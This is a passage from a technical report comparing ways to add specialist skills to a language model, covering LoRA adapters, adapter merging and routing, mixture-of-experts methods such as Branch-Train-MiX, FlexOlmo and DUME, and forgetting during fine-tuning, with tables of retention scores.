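| 128 | 1,048,576 | 6.3% | 73% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 512 | 4,194,304 | 25% | 92% |

Hugging Face recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning and ranks 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion weights, almost a tenth as many as the model itself, though rank 8 was enough in Baseten's experiment.

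### Newer tests, and one that disagrees

Two tests from 2026 support the claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on narrow tasks. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), researchers trained a model to recognise unsafe prompts, 15 times with each method. LoRA reached 84.45% accuracy and full fine-tuning 84.07%. An earlier round had been inconclusive. Between rounds, the researchers changed only one training setting, the learning rate, which they selected separately for each method.

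*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no detectable difference between methods on an image model when the adapters trained only 0.26% as many weights as the model has. Raising the rank above 4 didn't improve results. But with three runs per method, the uncertainty was about three times the measured difference, so there could still be a real gap.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, reached the opposite conclusion for multi-step procedures. They drew flowcharts for booking travel, giving technical support for Zoom, and handling an insurance claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote thousands of conversations that followed the flowcharts, and the researchers trained models on these conversations without showing the models the flowcharts. Claude then played the customer in 200 test conversations per model and graded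 the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the grades for carrying out the procedure correctly.

| Procedure | Steps in the chart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, 3-billion-weight model | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 8-billion-weight model | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance, 8-billion-weight model | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The travel adapters finished at least 95% of their conversations, but they skipped decisions or ended too early. A second grader, GPT-4.1, also preferred full fine-tuning in every comparison, though by smaller margins.

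We wouldn't expect this failure from the storage argument, since the travel data contained only 1,912 conversations and the adapters covered both attention and feed-forward layers. Dennis and colleagues blame the low rank itself. They measured the changes that full fine-tuning had made and found that the best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of their total squared size. But Yadav and colleagues showed with their trimmed specialists that a skill may not depend on all of those changes, so we can't infer from size alone how much of the skill a low-rank approximation would lose.

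The training settings may explain part of the result. Dennis and colleagues used one LoRA learning rate, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, the ratio Thinking Machines Lab recommends. But they set α to twice the rank, while the lab kept it at 32. At rank 128, the factor α / r is 2 for Dennis and colleagues and 0.25 for the lab, so the same learning rate produces early changes eight times as large. This could be why the travel scores fell as the rank rose, but it can't explain the score of 2.50 at rank 16, where both choices give the same α.

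Their most important finding is that the rank-32 adapter had a lower loss than full fine-tuning on held-out travel conversations (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much less well. Equal loss evidently doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, and Thinking Machines Lab compared supervised training by loss alone. Its reinforcement-learning comparison is better evidence about skill because it counted correct answers. Our company should therefore judge a coding adapter by whether its programs run, and also test full fine-tuning if the work involves many dependent steps.

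*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that high-rank adapters often concentrate their changes in far fewer directions than their rank allows. Adding a training term that spreads the changes across more directions also reduced forgetting.

### Swapping adapters in for each request

A company with several adapters can keep them separate and apply the right one to each request. This preserves everything each adapter learned and leaves the base model's other skills untouched when no adapter is active. At two bytes per weight, a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 100 megabytes, while another full copy of the model would take 16 gigabytes.

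If the developer folds an adapter into the base weights, every request in a batch has to use that adapter, as Hu and colleagues noted. *Multi-adapter serving* removes this limitation. *Punica* (2023) describes a system that keeps one copy of the base model in memory. When requests in a batch use different adapters, the system multiplies all the inputs by W₀ together, then computes the small products with A and B separately, grouping requests that use the same adapter. To start serving a new adapter, it loads only that adapter's A and B.

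*S-LoRA* (2023) extends the idea to thousands of adapters on one machine, managed in a shared pool of memory. When the adapters themselves take up too much space, developers can compress them together, as *Compress then Serve* (2024) does in experiments with up to 500 adapters. According to Thinking Machines Lab, standard serving programs such as vLLM can now serve multiple adapters.

This is the easiest arrangement for our company, because the software that now forwards programming requests could select a coding adapter instead. It becomes harder when nobody knows in advance which skill a request needs.

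### Why are adapters harder to merge than full models?

A merged adapter doesn't need anyone to choose. The arithmetic is easy, because two adapters add up to one larger adapter. If the developer places B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacks A₁ on top of A₂, the product is exactly

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

*FURINA* (2025) uses this identity to fold a group of adapters into the base model. Two rank-16 adapters add up to one of rank at most 32, with no loss of information. But both now act on every input, so they can interfere with each other like any two task vectors.

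Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately keeps the rank at 16, but it gives

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms pair one adapter's input patterns with the other's output patterns, and no training run produced those pairings. This shortcut works if the adapters started training with the same random A, but adapters from different developers usually didn't.

Adapters merge badly even when developers add the full matrix products. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) trained LoRA versions of the eight CLIP image specialists from the early task-arithmetic experiments. On the smallest CLIP model, retention after merging was 63.7%, compared with 76.5% for fully fine-tuned specialists.

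In absolute terms, the merged adapters scored about 51% on average, only slightly above the 48.4% that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured for the base model. The separate adapters averaged 84.1%. The two research groups may have tested slightly differently, but on these figures merging the adapters closed less than a tenth of the gap between the base model and the separate adapters. Merging full models had closed about 55%.

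The proposed explanation is that LoRA specialists are poorly aligned with each other. The researchers fed the same images to pairs of specialists and compared what each one's weight changes added to the network's internal numbers. These additions were very similar across tasks with full fine-tuning, but much less similar with LoRA, perhaps because each adapter can respond only to the few input patterns that suit its own training data.

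This seems to contradict the view that task vectors merge best when they are at right angles. The angle between task vectors is not enough to predict what the merged network will compute, as a small example in the same paper shows. A network multiplies its input by a first weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second weight. Both weights are zero in the base. Specialist A has weights (1, 1) and gives positive outputs only for positive inputs, while specialist B has weights (−1, 1) and does so only for negative inputs. Their task vectors are at right angles, yet adding them gives a network with weights (0, 2), which outputs zero for every input.

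### Two repairs for merged adapters

The same researchers proposed a repair called KnOTS, which rewrites all the adapters in shared terms before merging them:

1. Place the adapters' weight changes for one layer side by side in a wide matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find a common set of output directions, with their strengths.
3. Describe each adapter by the input patterns that trigger those common directions.
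4. Merge these descriptions with an existing method such as TIES, and multiply the result back into ordinary weights.

With plain addition, this gives the same result as task arithmetic. It can help TIES, because the sign vote then compares changes that lead to the same output. On the eight image tasks, it raised retention from 63.7% to 68.0%. It still helped at rank 768, the full width of the model, so low rank can't be the only reason TIES struggles with adapters.

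*Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (Lee, Jeong and Yoon, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026) describes a method that instead learns how strongly to apply each adapter in each layer. The method measures the *null-space ratio*, which is how much of a layer's input the adapter's A matrix discards. In the 3 by 3 example, A turned (2, −1, 0) into zero, so the ratio is 1. For (1, 2, 0), which matches A's pattern exactly, the ratio is 0, and for (1, 1, 0) it is 0.32.

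They found that this ratio falls during LoRA training and that models are more accurate on inputs with a low ratio. To merge adapters, they run examples of each task through the merged model, compute the ratio for that task's adapter, and adjust the coefficients to lower the average ratio. This requires inputs from every task but no correct answers. Learning the coefficients took 13 minutes for a model that answers questions about images.

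The table gives average retention in percent. The inference tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last three rows come from Lee, Jeong and Yoon, and the others from the KnOTS paper.

| Adapters merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | KnOTS with TIES | Null-space method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight image classifiers, smallest CLIP | 63.7 | 63.7 | 68.0 | – |
| Eight image classifiers, large CLIP | 74.4 | 75.2 | 78.2 | – |
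| Six inference tasks, Llama-3-8B | 90.2 | 90.0 | 92.9 | – |
| Six inference tasks, Llama-3-8B, newer test | 90.9 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| Six tasks with images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Twenty mixed vision tasks | 77.2 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 92.0 |

On the inference tasks, KnOTS scored 2.9 points higher than TIES in its inventors' test but 1.4 points lower in the newer one. The newer adapters covered only two of the four attention matrices that the older ones did, and the implementations may also differ. A gain that disappears after such a small change is unreliable. Song and Zheng note more generally in their survey that methods for merging full models don't carry over directly to adapters.

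The null-space method has a large advantage only on the twenty vision tasks. On those that involve labelling every point of an image, it kept about 86% of the specialists' scores, while task arithmetic kept 1% to 5%. On the LLaVA tasks, it beat TIES by only 0.9 points. The base model without any adapter already reached about 64% of the specialists' scores on these tasks, and the best merge closed roughly half of the remaining gap. The merged model also lost more on some tasks than on others, keeping 97% of the specialist's score on one image-captioning test but only 60% on questions about diagrams.

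All six inference tasks involve nearly the same kind of question, which is probably why their adapters merge so well. Coding and translation have much less in common, and none of these experiments merged a coding adapter.

### Routing between adapters, compared with merging

*Routing* keeps the adapters separate and selects among them within the network. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) compared routing with merging and with ensembling, which runs the model once with each adapter and averages the predicted probabilities. They used Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, and a public library of 256 adapters, each trained on a different language task. For most of the comparison, they replaced these with ten adapters, each trained on a cluster of similar tasks, and measured the average loss over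 all 256 tasks without labelling the inputs by task.

In the best version of routing, a small trained matrix in each layer turns the network's current hidden state into ten coefficients, one for each adapter. The mixture can therefore change from layer to layer and from token to token, while in a merge it is the same for every input. This routing had the lowest loss of all the methods, close to that of an ideal system that always uses the right adapter. Ensembling had the next lowest loss. Every kind of merging did worse than both, though learning the merge coefficients improved on a plain average.

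When pairs of adapters were mixed in different proportions, the combined loss on the two tasks did not rise sharply at intermediate proportions. Choosing the right adapter for each input still worked better. A merge can therefore avoid a sharp rise in loss and still fail to use much of what its adapters learned.

The comparison measures loss, not retention, and the procedure experiments by Dennis and colleagues give reason to be cautious about loss. Ensembling also doesn't always beat merging. In the KnOTS experiments, a merged model beat an ensemble by 43.6% to 40.7% when both had to choose among the labels of all eight image tasks at once. The ensemble used the most confident model's answer, and some models were confidently wrong about images from tasks they hadn't trained on.

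The best version of routing must be trained on examples from all the tasks, and its routing matrices can contain more weights than the adapters. A simpler method, Arrow, needs no such training. It finds the input direction to which each adapter responds most strongly, then favours the adapters whose directions best match the current hidden state. Lotfi and colleagues also grouped the original adapters by similarity, merged them within each group, and trained a router between the groups. When the router started from Arrow's directions, this approach beat all the merging methods without retraining any adapter. But a router can choose badly when a request is unlike anything in its training data, and Song and Zheng warn that the model may then fail outright.

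A large library also contains a lot of duplication. In the collection of 256, 58 adapters weren't the best available for the task they had trained on. Choosing the best adapter for each task from a selection of 150 gave the same average loss as choosing from all 256. A company that collects adapters should therefore test them against each other before it pays to store them, merge them or route between them. Lotfi and colleagues also trained one adapter on all 256 tasks together, and it did worse than even a plain average of the ten. In the full-model experiments, joint training usually beat merging. The difference may be that a single adapter had too little capacity for so many tasks.

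All these tests measure one skill at a time. A request for a program that solves a statistics problem in Japanese needs several at once. Swapping uses only one adapter, so it can't supply them all unless somebody has trained that adapter on the combination. Merging and soft routing can apply parts of several adapters within the same layer, so in principle they could handle such a request. High scores on separate tests of programming, statistics and Japanese don't show that they would, so a company that expects mixed requests has to test those directly.

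## How does a mixture of experts keep absorbed specialists apart?

A mixture of experts keeps each specialist's version of a layer as a separate expert, and a router chooses between them for each token. This avoids the cancellation that damages merges, but the model grows with every specialist it absorbs.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture of experts usually replaces each of a transformer's feed-forward layers with several parallel ones. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the network, the output is

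y = g₁(x) E₁(x) + g₂(x) E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x) Eₙ(x)

where E₁ is the first expert and g₁ is the share that the router gives it. The router is a matrix with one row per expert, and multiplying it by x gives one score per expert. The router keeps the *k* highest scores, converts them into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives every other expert a share of zero. Here is an invented example with k = 2.

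| Expert | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.0 | 73% |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 27% |
| Encyclopaedia | 0.0 | 0 |
| General | −1.0 | 0 |

The network runs only the first two experts and adds 73% of one output to 27% of the other. The next token may go to different experts. The same token may also go to different experts in the next layer, because each layer has its own router.

To turn a specialist into an expert, a developer copies its feed-forward layers into these parallel slots. The attention layers have only one slot, which the specialists must share. Most methods average the specialists' attention weights, so this part of the network is still merged. The usual justification for averaging, given in *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024), is the assumption that attention layers specialise less than feed-forward layers.

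### From copies of one model to separate specialists

In *sparse upcycling*, a method from 2022, the developer makes several identical copies of a single model's feed-forward layers, adds a router with random weights, and continues training. The router's shares add up to 1 and the copies are identical, so at first the network computes exactly what the original did. The copies diverge as they receive different tokens. This gives a trained model more capacity, but it doesn't absorb any existing specialist. All the experts also have to train together on all the data, and the machines must constantly exchange updates.

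*Branch-Train-Merge*, also from 2022, removes that communication. It makes several copies of a whole model and trains each one separately on its own kind of data. For each prompt, it picks the specialists whose training data looks most like the prompt and averages their probabilities for the next token. Because the result is an ensemble of complete models, it doesn't count as absorption, and the developer can't fine-tune it as one model.

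Branch-Train-MiX trains the specialists separately. It puts their feed-forward layers side by side as experts and averages everything else. It then trains the whole network briefly on all the data, which teaches the router where to send tokens and adjusts the attention layers to make up for the averaging.

### How much skill Branch-Train-MiX kept

Sukhbaatar and colleagues started from Llama-2 7B and trained one specialist on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They added the unchanged Llama-2 as a fourth, general expert, then trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens, with two experts active per token. The table compares this model with the alternatives. "One ordinary model" is Llama-2 7B trained further on the same data without any experts.

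| Model | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Reasoning | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 40.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 16.3 | 24.5 | 40.0 | 66.1 | 45.4 |
| One ordinary model | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 44.5 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 43.4 |
| Sparse upcycling, same data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 46.3 |
| Sparse upcycling, similar compute | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 62.9 | 47.3 |
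| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 47.9 |

The mathematics specialist scored 29.2 on the mathematics tests, and the code specialist scored 36.0 on the code tests. Branch-Train-MiX therefore retained about 94% of the mathematics score and 95% of the code score, and in both cases closed about 90% of the gap between the base model and the specialist. It also avoided the specialists' forgetting. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the code specialist scored only 29.9, compared with 58.5 for the base model.

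These skills were probably already in the experts before the final training stage, although that stage used the specialists' own data and could have retaught some of them. In a shorter test with 10 billion tokens of joint training, freezing the experts made no real difference to the average score (34.7 frozen, 34.6 unfrozen).

Sparse upcycling is the most informative comparison because it has the same size and structure but starts from copies of one model. On the same data, it did slightly better than Branch-Train-MiX in mathematics and code, so most of Branch-Train-MiX's advantage over the ordinary model in those two fields seems to come from having more weights rather than from training the specialists separately. Separate training helped preserve world knowledge, and it was faster. The whole Branch-Train-MiX process covered 533 billion tokens in 926 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics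 processor running for one day), while sparse upcycling covered 252 billion tokens in 1,007 GPU-days and scored 0.6 points lower on average.

Joint training took 23% of the compute, or about 213 GPU-days. Our company would still have to run that stage even if it downloaded a finished coding specialist. It would also need training text for every skill, including text like the base model's pretraining data.

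### When the router ignores an expert

A routing failure can reinforce itself. An expert that never gets one of the highest scores receives no tokens, so training never improves it and nothing leads the router to start using it. Researchers call such an expert a *dead expert*. The Vector Institute's explainer *Mixture-of-Experts* similarly warns that an unconstrained router may keep sending too many tokens to the same few experts.

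This happened to the code expert in Branch-Train-MiX. Without a correction, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert at all. The standard correction is *load balancing*, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = α N (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … )

Here *N* is the number of experts, u₁ is the first expert's average share of the output, p₁ is the average probability that the router assigns it before discarding the low scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts are used equally, each product is 1/16 and the penalty is α. If one expert has a share and a probability of 1, the penalty is 4α.

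Load balancing brought the code expert back into use and made it the most used expert for both code and mathematics. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 19.5 to 27.4, while its score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 34.6 to 29.8. Forcing a router to use every expert can therefore move tokens away from the expert that handles them best.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested mixing the specialists within each expert. They cut every specialist's feed-forward layers into four pieces and built each expert from one piece of each specialist. After the same 10 billion tokens of joint training, the average score was 22.2 instead of 34.7.

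### FlexOlmo: experts trained without pooling the data

Joint training requires someone to hold all the data. A hospital and a newspaper might be willing to contribute to a model but unable to hand over their records or archives. In *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each owner trains an expert privately and shares only its weights.

All the owners start from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and has trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner then does the following:

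1. Build a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layers.
2. Freeze the first expert and all the attention layers.
3. Train the second expert on the private data, along with its row of the router.
4. Send the trained expert and its router row to whoever assembles the final model.

The assembler places the experts side by side and stacks their router rows into one matrix. The attention layers are still identical in every copy, so the assembler doesn't need to average them.

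Stacking the rows creates a problem because no training run compared the private experts with each other. The coding row, for example, learned when to choose the coding expert over the public one, but not over the mathematics expert. To address this, Shi and colleagues start each row from the average *embedding* of the owner's documents, a list of numbers that represents their content, so that different fields begin with different rows. They also subtract a little from each private expert's score, which makes the public expert the default in doubtful cases. Finally, the assembler can choose to tune the router on public texts that resemble the private data.

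Shi and colleagues simulated seven private collections: mathematics, code, news, creative writing, academic papers, educational texts and Reddit posts. They trained one expert on 50 billion tokens from each. The complete model has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for any one token, and they evaluated it on 31 tasks. The table shows the averages and the five groups of tasks closest to the private data. The specialist column gives the score of an ordinary 7-billion-weight model trained on the same collection as the expert for that field.

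| Tasks | Public model | Specialist | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo | FlexOlmo's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 | 91% |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 | 82% |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 | 104% |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 92% |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 | 104% |
| Average of all groups | 42.4 | – | 47.6 | 52.4 | – |

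FlexOlmo beat Branch-Train-Merge, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, by 10.1% in relative terms. Shi and colleagues also report a 41% relative gain over the public model, but their average scores rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%. Averaging the relative gains of the individual groups doesn't give 41% either, because the coding score alone grew more than fifteenfold from a very low starting value.

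FlexOlmo's weakest result was on code, where it scored below both the coding specialist and Branch-Train-Merge. Tuning the router lowered the score further, from 18.6 to 17.2. Cohere's merge also retained coding less than any other skill.

In an earlier comparison with only four experts, Shi and colleagues measured how much keeping the data private had lowered FlexOlmo's score. They trained a standard mixture of experts on the combined data. With the same compute as FlexOlmo, it could be trained on only half the data and scored 46.3, compared with FlexOlmo's 47.8. With twice the compute and all the data, it scored 51.5.

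An owner can also withdraw, in which case the assembler deletes the owner's expert and its router row without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. Deletion has so little effect elsewhere because the private data never changed the shared attention layers. In Branch-Train-MiX, by contrast, joint training lets every owner's data affect the whole network. Being able to withdraw an expert also gives its owner some bargaining power over price.

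Sharing the weights still leaks a little of the data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked how many each model could complete almost word for word. The ordinary mathematics specialist reproduced 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo 0.7%, and the public model, which had never trained on them, 0.1%. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy, a technique that mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one example.

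### Why specialists trained alone fit together badly

The frozen public model is the most important part of FlexOlmo's design. With it, the assembled model averaged 46.7 in the four-expert comparison, before router tuning. When Shi and colleagues instead trained each specialist freely on its own data, the average fell to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9, and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

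Shi and colleagues found that freely trained specialists move too far from each other and from the model they started as. A feed-forward layer learns to work on the numbers that the rest of its network passes to it. For example, a coding specialist's attention layers might learn to mark an unclosed bracket in a particular way, and its feed-forward layers might learn to respond to that mark. Averaging those attention layers with a poetry specialist's would weaken or erase the mark, giving the coding expert input that it never saw in training. FlexOlmo prevents this by freezing the attention layers. Each new expert also trains beside the frozen public expert, so it learns to produce outputs that mix well with the public expert's and, indirectly, with those of the other experts.

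Branch-Train-MiX succeeds with freely trained specialists, but it uses 80 billion tokens of joint training to repair the mismatch. When Shi and colleagues restricted its joint training to public text, it averaged 40.0 and scored 16.8 in mathematics, where the specialist had scored 50.4.

### Computing the router instead of training it

A company that downloads its specialists can't ask their makers to retrain them against a frozen model, and it may not be able to afford joint training. Fanì and Ersoy's DUME method (*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, 2026) assembles the network as in Branch-Train-MiX, with averaged attention layers, but calculates the router directly instead of training it.

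It treats routing as a classification problem. The developer collects some text from each field and runs it through the network, sending every token to the expert for its field. At each layer, the developer records the numbers that reach the router. Let X be the table of these numbers, with one row per token, and let Y hold a 1 in the column of the token's field and 0 elsewhere. The router should turn X into something close to Y. *Ridge regression*, a standard statistical method, gives the best such matrix in one step:

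W = (XᵀX + εI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and the small constant ε keeps the router's weights from becoming too large. Both XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over tokens, so a developer can add or remove a specialist later by adding or subtracting its tokens' contributions and solving the equation again. DUME uses a single expert per token, so running the model takes about as much computation as running one of the specialists.

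Fanì and Ersoy tested it on the MergeBench specialists for mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and instruction following. The table gives retention in percent. The "Correct field" version is given the field of each question, so it always uses the matching expert.

| Base and method | Mathematics | Multilingual | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3B* | | | | |
| Plain averaging | 45.8 | 100.1 | 102.3 | 57.2 |
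| Branch-Train-MiX | 43.7 | 99.8 | 105.1 | 59.0 |
| DUME | 92.0 | 100.4 | 108.1 | 86.9 |
| Correct field | 97.0 | 100.2 | 97.9 | 84.0 |
| *Gemma-2 9B* | | | | |
| Plain averaging | 115.7 | 89.9 | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 121.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 | 43.7 |
| DUME | 130.4 | 96.5 | 107.7 | 81.6 |
| Correct field | 105.7 | 97.9 | 104.4 | 88.2 |

On Gemma, DUME's average retention is 104%, but it falls to 95% without mathematics. Fanì and Ersoy found that the mathematics specialist had overfitted to its training data, which made it easy to beat. On Llama, the coding and multilingual columns are weak tests of retention, because every specialist reached at least 82% of the best score in both, whatever its own field. DUME retained far more than plain averaging did in the other two columns, which are a fairer test.

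Gemma's coding result is the most encouraging so far for our company. Averaging the four specialists kept 72.5% of the coding score, while DUME kept all of it without further training. But this is a single test of short programs, and Fanì and Ersoy don't report how much the score varied over repeated runs.

Branch-Train-MiX does surprisingly badly in this comparison. Fanì and Ersoy say they fine-tuned only the router, whereas Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the entire network, so the table doesn't show how well the full method performs.

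The "correct field" rows show how much averaging the attention layers lowers scores. Even with the right expert for every token, the Llama model lost 16% of its instruction-following score. The router can't have caused that loss, so it must come from the layers that the specialists share. Fanì and Ersoy found a similar loss for legal text in another experiment, with 1-billion-weight models they trained themselves.

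These losses are much smaller than the collapse that Shi and colleagues saw when they joined freely trained specialists. The most likely reason is that MergeBench's specialists had ordinary fine-tuning and stayed closer to their base, while FlexOlmo's had each trained on 50 billion further tokens. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in plain merges, which broke down when the specialists had moved far from the base. DUME is therefore untested on the heavily trained coding models that a company would most like to absorb.

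The method needs only a little labelled text for each field. With 20 labelled samples, the Llama model kept over 99% of the average it reached with 820.

### Adding parts to an existing mixture of experts

Many large models are already mixtures of experts, but an ordinary mixture of experts usually has no separate coding part that a developer could replace. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Any piece of writing contains all of these, so any task needs nearly all the experts.

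EMO forms usable groups of experts during pretraining. It has 128 experts, eight of them active per token. For each training document, the router averages its expert scores over all the tokens to pick a pool of experts, then selects each token's experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random so that the model works with groups of different sizes. The documents have no subject labels, but each one usually stays on one subject, so experts used together come to specialize in the same field. The groups in the finished model correspond to subjects such as health or US politics.

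The ordinary load-balancing penalty works against this design because it pushes the tokens of a few documents towards many experts. Wang and colleagues solved this by calculating the penalty over a much larger set of documents, so each document can use few experts while the whole set uses all of them.

EMO has 14 billion weights, 1 billion of them active per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary mixture of the same size and training data, on academic questions from 16 subject areas. When they kept only the 32 most relevant experts for each subject, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model about 10. With 16 experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. A handful of example questions was enough to find the relevant experts. The complete EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary one on four of five groups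 of tests, so the modular structure may slightly reduce performance.

In one preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues took 32 experts out of EMO, fine-tuned them as a small model, and put them back in their original places. The complete model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the small model on its own. None of the published tests involved programming.

Other researchers add new experts to a model and leave the old ones in place. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for new languages in *MoE-LPR*. They froze the original weights to protect the languages the model already knew, trained only the added experts, and then taught the router to balance old and new languages. *LEGO* is a method for models that are already mixtures of experts. Training such a model on a new field can overwrite its routers, so that it loses access to skills its experts still have. To reduce this risk,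 LEGO steers tokens from the new field towards the new experts and keeps the old experts' weights close to their previous values.

### What separate experts cost

Keeping specialists apart takes memory because each one needs its own feed-forward layers. In Llama-2 7B, these layers hold about 4.3 billion of the 6.7 billion weights, so every absorbed specialist adds 4.3 billion. At two bytes per weight, an assistant of this size with one coding expert takes about 22 gigabytes, compared with 13 for the assistant alone and 27 for two complete models. A mixture of experts saves only about a fifth of the memory needed to run both models side by side. Inactive experts also take up memory, since the model may use them for the next token.

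Training such a model takes far more memory. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per weight for the model, its gradients and the training algorithm's running averages. A mixture with 535 billion weights therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes, more than 40 times what one current Nvidia B200 chip can hold, even though only about 23 billion weights are active for each token.

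The amount of computation depends on how many experts are active. DUME uses one, so running it takes about as much computation as running a single specialist. FlexOlmo uses more, and a version with three active experts took 2.5 times the computation of an ordinary 7-billion-weight model.

Since the memory saving is small, a mixture of experts is worth using only if it combines skills better than simple forwarding does. Shi and colleagues tested forwarding by having a language model classify each request and send it to one specialist. The average score was about 40 with either of two classifiers, against 47.8 for FlexOlmo. Scores on individual skills varied much more between the classifiers, with mathematics scoring 41.5 under one and 21.5 under the other. On coding, however, the better classifier reached 20.7 and FlexOlmo 17.3. A company whose programming requests are easy to recognise might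 therefore get better programs by keeping its present arrangement and replacing the paid specialist with a downloaded one.

Routers inside the network make mistakes, just as routers between LoRA adapters do. On the Llama specialists, average retention was 71% when tokens were sent to random experts and 97% with DUME's router, so a badly calibrated router can lose most of what the experts add.

Branch-Train-MiX and DUME average the attention layers, so, like plain merging, they need specialists from the same base model. FlexOlmo is stricter because each expert must have been trained against the same frozen public model, which a coding model from the internet almost certainly wasn't.

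## When does learning a new skill make a generalist worse?

Training a generalist's existing weights on a new skill can make it worse at old skills that depend on the same weights. A mixture of experts protects the old skills by giving new ones their own layers.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0).

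| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained on the new task only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on both tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the error. In the new task the second input is zero, so weight 2 has no effect and only weight 1 changes. The model then solves the new task but no longer solves the old one, and no example in the new data corrects this. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training reaches them only if the data includes examples of both.

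*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple statistical model that mixes an old and a new behaviour. Supervised training on only new examples reduces the old behaviour's share of the mixture to zero, even though the model could represent both.

Some evidence suggests that the same mechanism operates in real language models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 400 internal components that mattered most for each of several tasks. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more training on one tended to hurt performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, so changes to them caused some of the damage, but probably not all.

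### Negative transfer

Negative transfer harms the new skill rather than the old ones. To detect it, researchers need a control, such as the same model trained on the new task alone.

*A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) compares training Aya, a multilingual model with 7 billion weights, on three tasks separately and together. The training data had 5,000 English examples per task and increasing amounts of data in other languages. Training on all three tasks together made the model worse at mathematical reasoning than training on that task alone, but didn't cause a similar drop on the tasks that didn't require reasoning.

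The harmful influence can also come from earlier training. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) uses the term "negative transfer" for pretrained knowledge that interferes with a fine-tuning task. Our company could test for this by fine-tuning its assistant and the assistant's base model on the same programming data. If the base model ends up better at programming, the assistant's earlier training is the likely cause. Reviewing old data wouldn't fix that, but the company could train the skill separately, as a specialist or an adapter.

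### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained some models on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, and others on smaller sets of questions and answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and used LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256. They measured the new skills with HumanEval and GSM8K, and the old ones with the average of three multiple-choice tests on common sense and school science.

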